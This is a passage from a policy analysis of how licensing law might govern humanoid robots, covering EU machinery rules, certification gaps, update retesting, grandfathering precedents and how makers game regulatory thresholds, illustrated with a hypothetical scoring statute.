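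Part A contains six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. Four concern older technology, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The fifth covers safety components with at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning for "ensuring safety functions". The sixth, as Mahler explains, covers systems that meet the same description but are built into a machine.

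Because of the words "ensuring safety functions", self-evolving software puts a robot in Part A only if the software provides a safety function. Suppose a humanoid uses a large learned model to tidy a kitchen, but a simple, fixed circuit stops its arms when they meet resistance. The robot might score 90 under the imagined statute, but the model doesn't put it in Part A because the circuit provides the safety function. A much less able robot, which might score 30, could need an outside assessor if it relied on self-evolving software to recognise people and stop.

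"Self-evolving" is harder to interpret because, as Mahler points out, the regulation doesn't explain how the behaviour has to evolve. The term clearly seems to cover software that keeps learning in use. It is less certain whether it covers networks that the maker trained in advance and then froze, which make up much of the software in current robots.

The regulation also limits a robot to its defined tasks and movement space. But Mahler notes that users often choose the tasks, and that new software or a new hand may extend what the robot can do. The people who write the technical standards will have to decide how those limits may change.

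The European Commission can add machines to Part A without a new act of parliament. It has to find a serious inherent risk, based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and at least one further problem, such as a lack of recognised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Humanoids could plausibly qualify. The EU could then require outside assessment for every humanoid it covers, however intelligent, without having to agree on a scale for measuring intelligence.

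### How the 2026 omnibus changed the AI Act's role

Under the AI Act as first passed, a Part A machine with learned safety software would have been subject to two sets of rules. The Machinery Regulation's requirement for an outside assessor would also have made the software "high-risk" under the AI Act, so that Act's further requirements would have applied directly.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex. A machine's software can still count as high-risk, but most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They should reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and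 reporting of serious incidents.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational risk body, concludes that makers should in principle not need two separate assessments, but that this depends on what the Commission writes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a short notice from a German occupational safety commission, says the change was added late and remained contentious for a long time.

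From January 2027 to August 2028, the general machinery requirements may apply without the detailed ones for AI. EUROGIP reported that, as of August 2026, there were no recognised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has recognised them. An outside assessor could therefore have to approve a learned safety system before there is an agreed way to test it.

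### What robot certificates cover now

The main robot standards deal with bodies and movement. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the work areas around them. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that have to balance actively to stay upright.

Eide and Holt describe these standards as tests of what a robot does physically, such as how hard it hits something and whether it stops in an emergency. The standards don't test whether a robot understands an ambiguous instruction or knows when to refuse one. Eide and Holt have a commercial interest in pointing this out, but their description matches the purpose of the standards. The engineering association IEEE has projects on measuring the abilities of AI-controlled robots, though Eide and Holt write that none of them yet produces a certificate for robots in use.

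A humanoid called Mornine shows what a maker can get certified. In September 2025, AiMOGA Robotics' *World's First* (2025), a company press release, announced three European certificates from the testing company TÜV Rheinland:

- The machinery certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety. Functional safety means that protective systems, such as an emergency stop, work when needed.
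- The radio certificate covers interference and the stability of wireless signals.
- The cybersecurity certificate covers protection against attacks and the handling of personal data.

The company described this as certification of "both hardware and software". That is fair, but the software checks it lists concern security and safe control, and it mentions no test of planning or judgment in the press release. Mornine could presumably get the same certificates whether it scored 40 or 80 under the imagined statute.

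TÜV Rheinland issued the machinery certificate more than a year before the new regulation starts to apply. Mornine's CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU requirements, lets the company sell the robot in the EU but doesn't show that the robot is good at its job.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

Even physical safety is hard to certify for a humanoid. Cutting the power makes an ordinary factory arm safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency stop. To stop safely, the humanoid has to keep its motors running so that it can balance.

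In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap". They work for Siemens, which sells safety equipment for factories. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up and put down small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain (a row of light beams) guarded the open side. If a person broke a beam, a safety computer sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand still.

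Engineers rate such a system by how often it is likely to fail dangerously. The team used a conventional emergency stop for comparison:

| Part of the system | Dangerous failures per hour, conventional machine | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | $9.06 \times 10^{-10}$ | Engineers can calculate it with existing methods |
| Deciding to stop | $5.00 \times 10^{-9}$ | Engineers can calculate it with existing methods |
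| Stopping | $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ | Unknown |

The conventional system as a whole fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours. Its last part is a pair of switches that cut the power, and engineers know how often such switches fail. In the humanoid, the switches are replaced by the maker's own balancing software, running on a computer that nobody has rated for safety. No one has established how often that part fails, so the complete system has no rating.

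Stopping also takes time. If the robot has one foot in the air, it must first put that foot down, and braking too hard can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues estimate that, with the wireless delays they normally expect, the robot could take up to about 1.1 seconds to stand still after a person breaks the beam. If a signal took the full 192 milliseconds the system allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the width of the work area.

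The team cut the communication link in 12 trials, and each time the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are consistent with a true fall rate of up to 22 percent. The team left stopping distances and longer-term reliability for a later study and did not claim that the whole robot was certifiable.

A faulty update can make a factory arm move badly, but the power switch still works. On a humanoid, a change to the balancing software also changes the emergency stop. The study therefore implies that such an update should go back to a tester even if the robot's cognitive score stays the same.

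### Three rules for changes

EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change counts only if all of these are true:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes certain new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

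Anyone who makes such a change, except a private owner modifying a robot for personal use, takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. If a care home hired a contractor to connect its humanoid to a different AI model, and the change met all four conditions, the contractor would legally become the manufacturer.

The second condition excludes most updates from the maker, because makers plan them. The reason, according to Mahler, is that the maker's original risk assessment has to cover the machine's whole life, including how it is meant to evolve. This works if the maker can predict what an update will do, but it works less well for a learned model, which the maker may plan to retrain without knowing what new abilities will result.

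The American FDA uses a more detailed version of the same idea for medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their possible risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release changes that follow it without applying again. For example, the maker of software that reads X-rays could retrain it on new images as long as it still passed the agreed tests.

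Vehicle makers have a different system under UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU and many other countries. An authority first approves the company's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the company must check whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, and the approval authority must agree to any update that does. Vehicles can carry identification numbers for the approved software, so an inspector can tell which version is installed. If a remote update fails, the vehicle must return to the old version or enter a safe state.

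### From 57 to 64

Suppose a humanoid averages 57 under the imagined statute, below the 60-point threshold, so it doesn't need a licence. The maker then sends out a remote update, and the average rises to 64. Testers made 1,000 attempts with each version, enough to show clearly that the first scores below the threshold and the second above it.

| Ability | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
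| Perception | 72 | 58 |
| Planning | 48 | 76 |
| Physical execution | 56 | 58 |
| Interaction | 52 | 64 |
| Average | 57 | 64 |

The robot now plans much better but sees worse, perhaps because the maker replaced the vision software with a smaller network to make room for the planner. It will attempt more tasks in people's homes and is more likely to miss a child on the floor. The change in its average score shows only that it has become more able.

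The existing rules would treat the update as follows:

| Rule | Who judges the update first? | Would it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | The maker | No, if the maker planned it |
| FDA change control plan | The FDA, when it authorises the plan | Only if the result fell outside the plan's limits |
| UN Regulation 156 | The maker, through an approved process | Only if the original approval depended on these abilities |

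The FDA's approach suits this robot best, because the plan could limit results as well as methods. It might allow retraining as long as the average stayed below 60 and perception did not fall below 70. This update would break both limits. But the FDA's plans apply only to devices that already need its permission. A robot that scores 57 is exempt, so its maker would have no authorised plan limiting its updates.

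Lawmakers would therefore have to impose some duties on makers of exempt robots. They could require every exempt robot with a score above 50 to have a registered software version and a change plan.

### Which event should force a retest?

A robot should be retested with each new version of the software that controls how it perceives, plans, balances or moves, before customers' robots install that version. The retest can't wait until the score crosses 60, because only a test would show that it had. The size of an update is also a poor guide to whether a retest is needed, since a small change to a neural network can affect behaviour more than a large change to on-screen menus.

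At five minutes an attempt, a full test of 1,000 attempts takes about 83 hours, so testing every monthly update would take about 1,000 hours a year for one model. Ten identical robots could share the work, but a small company may not have ten to spare.

The maker could start with a short test of 140 attempts, which takes about 12 hours. With the same 5 percent error limit as before, the robot would have to score about 53 or less to show that it was still below 60. A robot with a true score of 57 would score that low only about one time in five, so its maker would usually have to pay for the longer test. The maker of a robot with a true score of 40 almost never would.

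An outside body should take over testing when the short test leaves doubt about which side of the threshold the robot is on, when a safety-critical ability gets worse, or when the balancing or stopping software changes. It should also recheck a random sample of the updates that makers classify as harmless, since the maker's own description of MCAS contributed to that failure. Each update should be compared with the last version that an outside body tested. Otherwise, seven updates of one point each could raise the robot's score from 57 to 64 without any single update looking important.

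If a humanoid's maker rents the robot's planner from an AI company, that company may replace the model overnight. The maker could insist on a fixed version in its contract and test each replacement before switching. Robots that learn in use have no release date to trigger a test, so they would need testing at regular intervals, along with limits on their independence like those in LEA.

Security fixes need an exception. If attackers can take control of a robot, its owner shouldn't have to wait 83 hours for a fix. The maker could send the fix immediately, test it afterwards and restore the previous behaviour if the results were bad. A humanoid should install any update while sitting down or held in a frame, in case the update makes it lose its balance.

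## What happens to robots already in use?

When a licensing law takes effect, lawmakers can exempt the robots people already own, restrict them, require changes to them or buy them back. The choice matters for years because owners tend to keep an exempt machine longer than they otherwise would, and old US coal plants are the best-documented case. Robots add a difficulty because, unlike a coal plant, an old robot can receive a new AI model overnight and become far more capable than when its owner bought it.

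The imagined statute requires a licence only for robots that score 60 or more, so a vacuum cleaner that scores 15 doesn't need one, whether it is old or new.

### Six ways to treat an old robot

Exempting existing things from a new rule is called grandfathering. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) explain in *Still your grandfather's boiler* that the term comes from voting laws in the segregated American South. States set high barriers to voting but exempted people with a grandparent who had been eligible to vote, which helped white citizens and hardly any Black ones.

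Suppose a care home already owns a humanoid that scores 64 when the law takes effect.

| Rule | What happens to the humanoid | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | The home never needs a licence for it | Old cars, when the US tightened emission standards for new ones |
| Exemption until a date | The home needs a licence after, say, three years | General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |
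| Exemption until modification | The home needs a licence once someone changes the robot significantly | US coal plants |
| Restricted use | The robot may work in the laundry but not near residents | Unlabelled drones in the EU |
| Compulsory retrofit | The home must add a safety feature | A Californian requirement for cars in the 1960s, which owners fought off |
| Buy-back | The home gets money for scrapping the robot | A proposed $250 payment for old American cars |

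*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives three reasons why lawmakers often exempt existing machines. Building a safeguard into a new machine usually costs less than adding it to an old one. Changing the rules after someone has paid for a machine seems unfair. Existing owners can also organise against a rule, as California's car owners did, while future buyers can't.

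For robots, the fairness argument is mostly about reliance. The care home bought its humanoid legally and may have planned its night shifts around it. If the maker has gone bankrupt, nobody may be left to submit the robot for testing, and the home could lose a working machine through no fault of its own.

But an old robot that drops a resident does as much harm as a new one. An exemption also gives established firms an advantage over newcomers, and Stavins considers this one reason established firms often support strict standards for new equipment. A company that had already placed thousands of untested robots in care homes could rent them out for less than a newcomer that had to pay for tests.

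Reliance seems to justify giving owners time or money, but it is a weaker reason for letting them use an untested robot near other people indefinitely.

### Coal plants that stayed open

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new power plants but left existing ones to the states. Congress added a stricter permit process, New Source Review, in 1977. In practice, a large new coal boiler needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, according to Bialek and colleagues. An existing boiler was exempt unless its owner modified it substantially.

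Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years, which would gradually end the exemption. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

That alone doesn't prove that the exemption kept them open, because boilers might last longer than lawmakers thought. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, separated the exemption's effect from that of state sulphur rules. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. By the study's rough estimate, the extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

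These figures imply that about 4 percent of boilers would normally retire each year, compared with 1.6 percent of exempt ones. At those rates, 29 of 100 ordinary boilers would still be running after 30 years, compared with 62 of 100 exempt ones.

Richard Revesz, one of the study's co-authors, has long criticized the exemption. He and Jack Lienke called it a "tragic flaw" in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. But other researchers have also found that regulation made power plants last longer. Stavins describes a study of 1969 to 1983 in which regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent.

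The effect on total pollution is less certain. The same study mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. Heutel's *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (2010) simulated power companies' decisions under different rules. In the simulation, stricter standards for new plants reduced investment in new boilers, as critics of the exemption would expect, but did not raise emissions, because many of the unbuilt boilers would have burned coal.

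Ending the exemption had a much larger effect in the simulation. In 1985, 87 percent of boilers were exempt from the federal standards for new plants. If Congress had ended the exemption that year, emissions in 1995 would have been 60 percent lower. The main harm may therefore have been that federal rules did not require owners of dirty boilers to make them cleaner.

Forcing existing coal plants to retrofit would have been expensive but probably effective. Synapse Energy's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), a consultancy study for American utility regulators, estimated that the exemption saved them about $9 billion a year. Holding them to the standards for new plants would have cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by about 75 percent without closing many of them. Other rules later narrowed the gap, but 22 percent of coal plants still had no equipment to control sulphur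 emissions in 2019, according to Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency's Duty* (2019).

### When repairs end the exemption

Exempting old machines until they are modified discourages maintenance, though it seems like a sensible compromise because owners must meet the new standard once a machine becomes something different. For example, a power company that replaced worn parts risked losing its exemption if the work crossed what Stavins calls "the murky line between upkeep and improvement".

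*Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that companies responded to this risk by investing less in old plants when officials were more likely to enforce the rule. Heutel cites research that found a similar fall in investment but no effect on operating costs, fuel efficiency or emissions, so the practical harm may have been small.

It could be larger for robots. A care home might put off replacing a humanoid's worn gripper, or refuse an update that helps the robot notice people, because either change could end the exemption. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by listing the repairs and security fixes that never count as modifications. They would still need a rule for updates that combine a security fix with a better planner.

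### Repair or scrap?

An exemption also affects what an owner does when a robot breaks. Stavins describes a simple rule for cars, which should work equally well for robots. The owner scraps the machine if

$$P - V < R$$

where $P$ is what the machine would be worth in working order, $V$ is its scrap value, and $R$ is the cost of repair. If new robots become more expensive because makers have to pay for tests, more buyers look for used ones. This raises $P$ for any robot they can still use without a licence. The figures below are invented.

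| Situation | Value in working order | Scrap value | Cost of repair | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | €6,000 | €1,000 | €6,000 | Scraps the robot |
| Permanent exemption | €8,000 | €1,000 | €6,000 | Repairs it |
| Permanent exemption, with a buy-back at €3,000 | €8,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 | Scraps it |

The exemption makes the repair worthwhile because the owner spends €6,000 and gains €7,000. A buy-back raises the broken robot's scrap value, so the owner scraps it instead.

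Something similar happened with American cars. Stavins reports Howard Gruenspecht's analysis of the stricter emission standards for new cars in 1981. The standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years, and people kept older, dirtier cars for longer. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 percent over the first four years, but by 1990 they were 4.5 percent lower than they would have been without the standards.

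Gruenspecht also calculated that a payment of $250 for scrapping a 15-year-old car would have produced lower emissions than the standards alone. Such payments might not work as well for robots if the owners who accept them are mainly those whose robots no longer work, because the authority would be paying for machines that were about to be scrapped anyway. A higher payment for robots in regular use would help, but it would cost more and require some proof of use.

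### Old drones, far from people

The EU gives new drones class labels, from C0 to C4, which determine where people may fly them. It let owners keep using unlabelled drones but limited where they could fly them. These limits apply in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior permission. Since 1 January 2024, an unlabelled drone may fly in subcategory A1 if it weighs less than 250 grams, or in A3 if it weighs less than 25 kilograms, according to the EU aviation safety agency's *FAQ n.140559*.

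In subcategory A3, the pilot must stay at least 150 metres from residential areas, with no bystanders around, according to DroneLicense.eu, a commercial training site. A drone with a C2 label may fly as close as 30 metres to bystanders, or 5 metres in low-speed mode. EASA doesn't require a retrofit or a sticker for old drones, so an owner can keep one but may have to fly it outside town.

The exemption applies only to drones that were on the market before 2024. EU Drone Port, another commercial site, explains that newer unlabelled models can't fly in the open category. Home-built drones have separate rules.

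The EU extended the deadline by a year from its original date of 1 January 2023 (Patras Drone Academy, *The use of Drones without marking is extended*). Buyers would otherwise have had little time to find a replacement, because the first labelled drone, a DJI model, appeared only in August 2022, with three from senseFly a week later (The Drone Girl, 2022). A robot law could cause the same problem if owners had to replace their machines before makers could get licences for new ones.

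Restricted use suits drones because an official can weigh a drone and see whether it is near a crowd. Neither check depends on the software or its age. It is unclear how many accidents the rule has prevented, but the reasoning applies well to robots. An untested humanoid that sorts linen behind a locked door can do little harm to residents, even if its score has risen from 64 to 85.

Old unlabelled drones are also exempt from Remote ID, a system that broadcasts a drone's identity and location, according to DroneLicense.eu. This makes the least-tested drones harder to trace. A robot law could avoid this problem by exempting old machines from testing but still requiring their owners to register them.

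### Medical devices from before 1976

American law began to require safety reviews for many new medical devices in 1976. According to the FDA, a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976 is exempt if it still has the same intended use and nobody has significantly changed it. The agency can end the exemption for a type of device by issuing a regulation that requires full approval.

The FDA took a long time to work through the old devices. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Issues First Mass Downclassification Of Preamendments Class III Devices* reports that the agency moved 38 types from the highest risk class to a lower one but had still taken no action on almost 30 others.

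The old devices also shaped the rules for new ones. A manufacturer can often avoid full approval by showing that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called a predicate. This route tends to be much cheaper and quicker, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. The predicate can be a product that is no longer sold.

The law's drafters apparently did not expect this route to become so important. O'Reilly, a law professor who helped draft the final text, recalls in *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 as Seen from the Insider's View* (2019) that they intended equivalence as a temporary measure. In 1988, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended changing the law so that the FDA could compare new devices with current products rather than pre-1976 ones. Makers now usually choose a recent device as the predicate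 (the device used for comparison), but that device may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier one.

Defenders of the system point out that the FDA checks more than a new device's resemblance to its predicate. According to FDA Law Blog, the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different safety questions. The blog describes this approach as well suited to devices of moderate risk.

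For robots, a series of comparisons could hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new humanoid were 5 percent more likely to drop a patient than the one before it. After ten generations, the risk would be 63 percent higher ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). The rule would forbid each increase, but testers might not notice it, because telling a drop rate of 2.1 percent from one of 2.0 percent would take hundreds of thousands of lifts. If the first robot in the series were exempt, nobody would have tested it.

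Lawmakers could prevent this by never accepting an exempt robot as evidence that a new one is safe. Every new model should have to meet the pass mark itself.

### Article 111 of the AI Act

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act contains several kinds of exemption for AI systems already on the market when its rules began to apply. The table gives the dates as amended in 2026, based on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

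| Type of AI | On the market or in use before | What Article 111 requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI intended for public authorities | The date that applies above | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even without changes |
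| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| AI that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Compliance with the rule on marking its output by 2 December 2026 |
| Parts of certain large EU computer systems | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |

A significant change in design is roughly the same idea as the substantial modification discussed in the previous section.

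Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the exemption for high-risk AI covers a whole model if its maker has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline, so the maker can continue to sell identical units afterwards. For example, a maker that sold one surgical robot in July 2028 could sell another 5,000 in the 2030s without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design stayed the same and the robots were not intended for public authorities.

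The exemption saves makers from having to certify a product twice, and it treats identical machines alike. But a hospital that buys its robot in 2031 has not relied on the old law, so the exemption protects the maker's investment more than the buyer's. It also gives the maker a reason to keep selling an old design.

Most humanoids and industrial robots count as machinery, for which the European Commission still has to write equivalent AI rules. The Commission could copy Article 111's exemption or write a narrower one that covers only individual robots already in use.

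### An old body with a new model

A robot's date of manufacture is a much poorer guide to what it can do than a coal boiler's. A boiler from 1975 remains recognisably the same boiler in 2005, but a robot can improve after it is built. In the simulated household contest described in the first section, better training raised one team's score with no change to the robot's body. An old humanoid may therefore be more capable than a newer one if its model is more recent.

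Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether an exemption still applies when a robot's software, owner or use changes. For example, an exempt humanoid might score 62 when the law takes effect. Two years later, the warehouse company that owns it installs an AI model that raises its score to 85, and a year after that the company sells it to a nursery.

| Exemption belongs to | After the new model | After the sale | Main weakness |
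|---|---|---|---|
| The body | Still exempt | Still exempt | The robot's ability can rise without limit |
| The software version | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence | Discourages updates, and someone could copy the old software onto new bodies |
| The owner | Still exempt | Needs a licence | A company can keep the exemption for decades |

Attaching the exemption to the robot's body gives the worst result, because an untested robot that would score 85 ends up among small children. But this rule is the easiest to apply, because a body has a serial number and remains a single object.

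Attaching the exemption to the software version works better for a law about cognitive ability, but it is harsh on owners who rent their robot's AI model. If the AI company replaces the model on its server, the robot loses its exemption even though the owner has done nothing. The law could give the owner 90 days to get a licence and restrict the robot to areas without bystanders in the meantime.

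The reliance argument best supports an exemption that belongs to the owner, because the warehouse bought the robot under the old rules and the nursery already knew about the new ones. The nursery can't inherit the exemption, so it has no reason to pay extra for it, and the resale price doesn't rise. The warehouse may still keep the robot longer to avoid buying a licensed one.

The most sensible exemption probably combines all three conditions. A robot would need a licence once its owner, body or software changed, except for security fixes and listed repairs.

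### What happens to 30,000 exempt robots?

Suppose 30,000 humanoids qualify for an exemption when the law starts, slightly more than China had registered by June 2026. If a fraction $r$ of them retire each year, the number left after $t$ years is

$$N_t = 30{,}000 \times (1 - r)^t$$

| Retired each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13,300 | 5,900 |
| 6% | 22,000 | 16,200 |
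| 5% | 23,200 | 18,000 |

If 15 percent retire each year, about 13,300 remain after five years. If the exemption makes used robots more valuable and the retirement rate falls to 5 percent, about 23,200 remain, or 9,900 more. The middle row shows the result if the retirement rate fell by 60 percent, as it did for coal boilers.

The boiler example may not apply as well to robots. Stavins expects exemptions to delay replacement most when machines last a long time, and a humanoid's joints and battery may wear out within a few years. He also expects exemptions to do more harm when new machines are much cleaner than old ones, or when old ones get worse with age. Robots do wear out, but new ones are less clearly safer, because they may also attempt harder tasks.

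The type of exemption can matter as much as the retirement rate. If makers could keep selling exempt models, as under Article 111, and sold 5,000 more at the end of each year, about 31,900 robots would be exempt after five years, even with 15 percent retiring annually. If the exemption instead ended on resale, and a tenth of the remaining robots were resold each year, only about 7,900 would still be exempt.

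### Which rule fits which risk?

No single rule suits all 30,000 robots. A lawmaker could sort them by what might go wrong.

| Risk | Rule that seems to fit best |
|---|---|
| The robot is too light and weak to injure anyone seriously | Permanent exemption, as long as its weight and force stay below set limits |
| The robot is dangerous only near people | Restricted use until it passes a test |
| Nobody has tested the robot, but it has no known fault | Exemption until a date, or until its software or owner changes |
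| The robot has a fault that an update or a cheap part can fix | Compulsory retrofit |
| The robot has a serious fault that nobody can fix at a reasonable price | A ban on use, with a buy-back |

Retrofitting a robot could be far cheaper than retrofitting a power plant, because the maker could send the same software update to every copy. The update might slow the robot's arms near people or stop it from lifting adults. But an update can't add a missing force sensor, and it isn't an option if the maker no longer exists.

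A buy-back is easiest to justify when the risk is serious and the number of robots is small. At €3,000 each, buying all 30,000 would cost €90 million, but buying 2,000 with a dangerous fault would cost €6 million. The maker should normally pay if the robot was defective when it was sold. Public money makes more sense if the robot met the old rules and only the law has changed.

For most of the others, a fixed deadline seems better than an indefinite exemption, provided officials can't keep postponing it. A 1960 American law gave makers of colour additives two and a half years to get approval for products already on sale, but let the FDA extend the deadline without limit. Some additives still had no approval half a century later, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010).

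The length of the exemption is a compromise between the interests of owners and those of the people around their robots. If 15 percent of robots retire each year, owners would have about 21,700 left to license, restrict or scrap after a two-year exemption, and about 13,300 after a five-year one. With the longer exemption, owners would have to make that decision for about 8,400 fewer robots, but people would have to live and work alongside untested machines for three more years.

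## How can makers and owners game the threshold?

Makers can design a robot to score just under the limit, give it a label the law doesn't cover, have it behave differently during the test, or add its best abilities afterwards. Owners can add abilities too. Companies have done similar things with drones, chips, cars and AI models, and much of it was legal because the rules had gaps.

Makers and owners have a reason to lower a robot's score under a trigger threshold and to raise it under a pass mark. If the imagined statute had a trigger at 60 and a pass mark at 75 on the same average, scores would probably cluster just below 60 and just above 75.

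Suppose a licence costs a maker €200,000 in tests, fees and delay, and each point it takes off the robot's score costs €20,000 in engineering and lost sales. Lowering a score $S$ to just under 60 is worthwhile if

$$20{,}000 \times (S - 60) < 200{,}000, \qquad \text{that is, if } S < 70$$

For makers willing to do this, a threshold of 60 works like one of 70. If they can remove points for €5,000 each, perhaps by switching off a feature during the test, it works like one of 100, and hardly any robot needs a licence.

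Lowering a score isn't always dishonest. If a maker sells the robot without its best planner, the robot really is less able, and the law has arguably worked. The law fails when the score falls but the danger stays the same. Different drafting faults allow this to happen:

| What the maker or owner does | Fault that permits it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Designs just under the limit | The limit applies to something that is cheap to change | Drones of 249 grams, and Nvidia's chips for China |
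| Chooses a convenient label | The maker's own description decides which rules apply | Tesla's driver-assistance software |
| Makes the product behave differently in the test | The test is predictable and easy to recognise | Volkswagen's diesel cars |
| Adds ability after the test | The law counts only what is present on test day | Larger batteries for light drones |
| Inflates the score | The maker can train on the test material or choose which results count | Rankings of AI chatbots |

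### Drones of 249 grams

The 250-gram limit for drones began in 2015, when the FAA asked a committee which recreational drones people should have to register. The committee calculated how fast and how hard a falling drone would hit someone and quickly recommended registration from 250 grams, according to the drone maker DJI. Other countries then adopted the same figure for many drone rules besides registration.

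DJI designed its Mini drones to weigh just under the limit. In Japan, where some rules started at 200 grams, it sold a 199-gram version of a drone that weighed 249 grams elsewhere. The two were the same size, and a DJI representative confirmed that the company had made the lighter one to fit the regulations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?*

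Japan's government then planned to cut its limit to 100 grams because more capable drones were appearing just under 200 grams, according to DroneXL's *Japan wants stricter rules for mini-drones* (2020). The lower limit now applies, according to Apollomaniacs' hobby-site page *DJI Mavic Mini*.

Britain made a similar change. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) accepted that 250 grams may once have been an appropriate threshold for its pilot test, but argued that many highly capable drones now weigh less. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors has had to take the free online test.

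DJI argues that its light drones make the skies safer, and a 249-gram drone will do less damage in a fall than a heavier one. But weight is a poor predictor of what a drone's camera can see or whether its pilot will fly it near an airport. Lowering the limit to, say, 100 grams would help only until somebody built a very capable drone that weighed less than that.

Designing this close to a limit also causes trouble for buyers. DroneXL (2025) reported that DJI sold the Mini 5 Pro as a 249.9-gram drone with a tolerance of 4 grams, so some units could weigh 253.9 grams and need registration in the US. A robot designed to average 59.9 would have the same problem, and its owner would find its score harder to check than a drone's weight.

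### Nvidia's chips for China

The American export rule of October 2022 restricted an AI chip only if it reached two limits, one on processing performance and one of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to Euronews (2022). Nvidia slowed its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

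The fault was the word "and". A chip had to reach both limits before it needed a licence, so Nvidia could lower the one that its customers would miss less. Officials concluded a year later that such chips were nearly as useful for training AI models, and rewrote the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on performance density:

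$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{total processing performance}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

The new rules put data-centre chips under the strictest controls if their performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and their density was at least 5.92. The area used to calculate density includes only circuits made with fairly modern methods. Without a density limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the performance limit. Officials said the change would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

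Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both were just below the thresholds for a lighter set of controls, which applied at a performance of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. In 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, according to Computer Weekly. In January 2026, it relaxed its policy and agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had written after the 2023 change that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year.

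The imagined statute has a fault similar to that of the 2022 rule, because its average lets a maker choose which ability to sacrifice. A warehouse operator may not care about small talk, so the maker can sell it a robot with a lower interaction score that plans and lifts as well as before.

### Level 2 on paper

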